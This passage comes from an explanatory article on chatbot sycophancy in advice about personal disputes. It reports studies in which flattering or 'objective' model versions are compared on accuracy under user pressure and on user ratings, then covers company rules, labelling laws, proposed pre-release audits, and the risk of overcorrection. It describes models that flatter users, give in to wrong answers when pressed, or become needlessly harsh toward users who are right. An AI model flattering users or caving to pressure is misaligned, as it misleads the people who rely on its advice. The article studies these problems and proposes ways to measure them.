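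The objective version was more reliable in several tests. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the objective version's final answer was correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version. On the paired Reddit conflicts, it judged both tellers not at fault in 19% of pairs, compared with 25% for the baseline and 63% for the strongly sycophantic version. Its improvement over the baseline was much larger for accepting the user's framing, which it did in 20% of replies, compared with 50% for the baseline.

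In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions and rated that version on five-point scales. One question was whether to make a four-day working week standard.

| Rating | Objective version | Baseline version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 |

People also found the objective version less respectful than each of the others. People's confidence in their own opinion fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% of discussions with the baseline.

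Naveed and Fain point out that this doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the study measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. People may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. Tone would be easier to fix. Pulipaka and colleagues' instructions to be both firm and warm made one model much less sycophantic without making it colder, which suggests that tone can be fixed, at least in simulated conversations. Naveed and Fain's participants didn't discuss quarrels, where a model's disagreement might hurt more.

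Based on these results, a company that judges its chatbot by users' ratings would have kept the baseline version and rejected the objective one. Most participants also chose flattery when Ibrahim and colleagues let them compare three assistants. A developer that makes its chatbot challenge users more therefore risks losing them to a competitor.

However, the sycophantic versions in Naveed and Fain's study got no significantly better ratings than the baseline, which was already agreeable. Companies that follow ratings would have reason to keep their AI as agreeable as it is, but little reason to make it more so.

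### What companies promise and what laws require

The large developers have published rules against flattery. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models not to be sycophantic, to keep the facts the same however a user phrases the question, and to act as a firm sounding board when someone wants criticism. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give honest opinions tactfully and to be even-handed on contested political subjects. OpenAI also says ChatGPT should help users think through relationship decisions, such as whether to break up, and not make them for the user.

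Such rules are easier to follow on questions of fact than on Ines's question. A model can give every user the same boiling point for water, but it has only the user's account of a quarrel. If Ines and Tom each give it a different account, it can follow the rules and still tell both of them that they were right. The rules also describe what a company intends, so only tests can show how its models behave.

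Legislators have concentrated on AI labels, the disclosure that seems to have the least effect. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, as Gallegos and colleagues note, and two American federal bills from 2023 called for similar ones. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if users might otherwise mistake it for a person. A New York bill, S9051B, would ban AI companion features considered unsafe for minors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite both state measures as examples of lawmakers' interest in warnings and argue that an AI label alone won't protect people from sycophantic advice.

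The labels still have a point, because people may have a right to know what they are talking to, whether or not it changes their minds. But a regulator that wanted to protect people like Tom would have to look at what chatbots tell them. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to audit models for sycophancy before release. Klem and Peters' comparison of websites with developer access suggests that these audits should cover the consumer product, since the same model can behave quite differently there than it does through developer access.

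### When the correction goes too far

A remedy for too much trust can leave people with too little. If warnings persuaded Ines to ignore everything a chatbot says about Tom, she would also ignore its criticism of her, which is the more informative kind of answer. Neither warning trial tested this. Ibrahim and colleagues gave every participant a chatbot that took their side, and Orchinik and Rand gave every participant one that tried to persuade them, so less influence was always an improvement. A better trial would include a chatbot that was right to challenge its user and check whether people who had seen the warning still listened.

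Harsher models have a similar problem. Suppose a developer makes its chatbot more critical of everyone, which lowers f from about 0.5 to 0.25 but also lowers s from 0.9 to 0.5. With p at 0.5, the probability that Ines is right when the chatbot affirms her is now 67%, barely more than the original 64%. The chatbot also fails to support half of the people who are right, up from one in ten. GPT-4.1's reaction to the instruction not to be sycophantic shows that this can happen in practice.

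A reply can also fail through false balance. If Tom had been lying to Ines for a year, a reply that found fault on both sides would be wrong, but it would be easy to mistake for fairness. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* holds that when a user has asked for help with a decision, a good answer names concrete signs that favour one option over the other.

People who have been hurt may also need warmth before they can consider anyone else's point of view. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees complained of AI that was "stiff, particularly cold", and one wanted it to acknowledge their feelings first and bring in their partner's perspective once they had calmed down. The chatbot can acknowledge that Ines is hurt without agreeing that Tom meant to hurt her.

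To tell whether a chatbot is challenging a user fairly or coldly, researchers have to decide what the situation calls for before they look at the reply. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) does this by having one model read only the user's post and classify whether good advice would need to question the user's account centrally, partly or not at all. A separate check, made without access to that classification, records how much the reply did question the account. Comparing the two can reveal chatbots that are too harsh as well as those that are too soft, although the first model, like the chatbot, has only the user's side of the dispute.

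Developers could report both how often their chatbot affirms people who are wrong in a personal dispute and how often it fails to affirm people who are right. A company that published only the first figure could improve it by making its chatbot more critical of everyone, including people like Ines who may have good reason to be angry.
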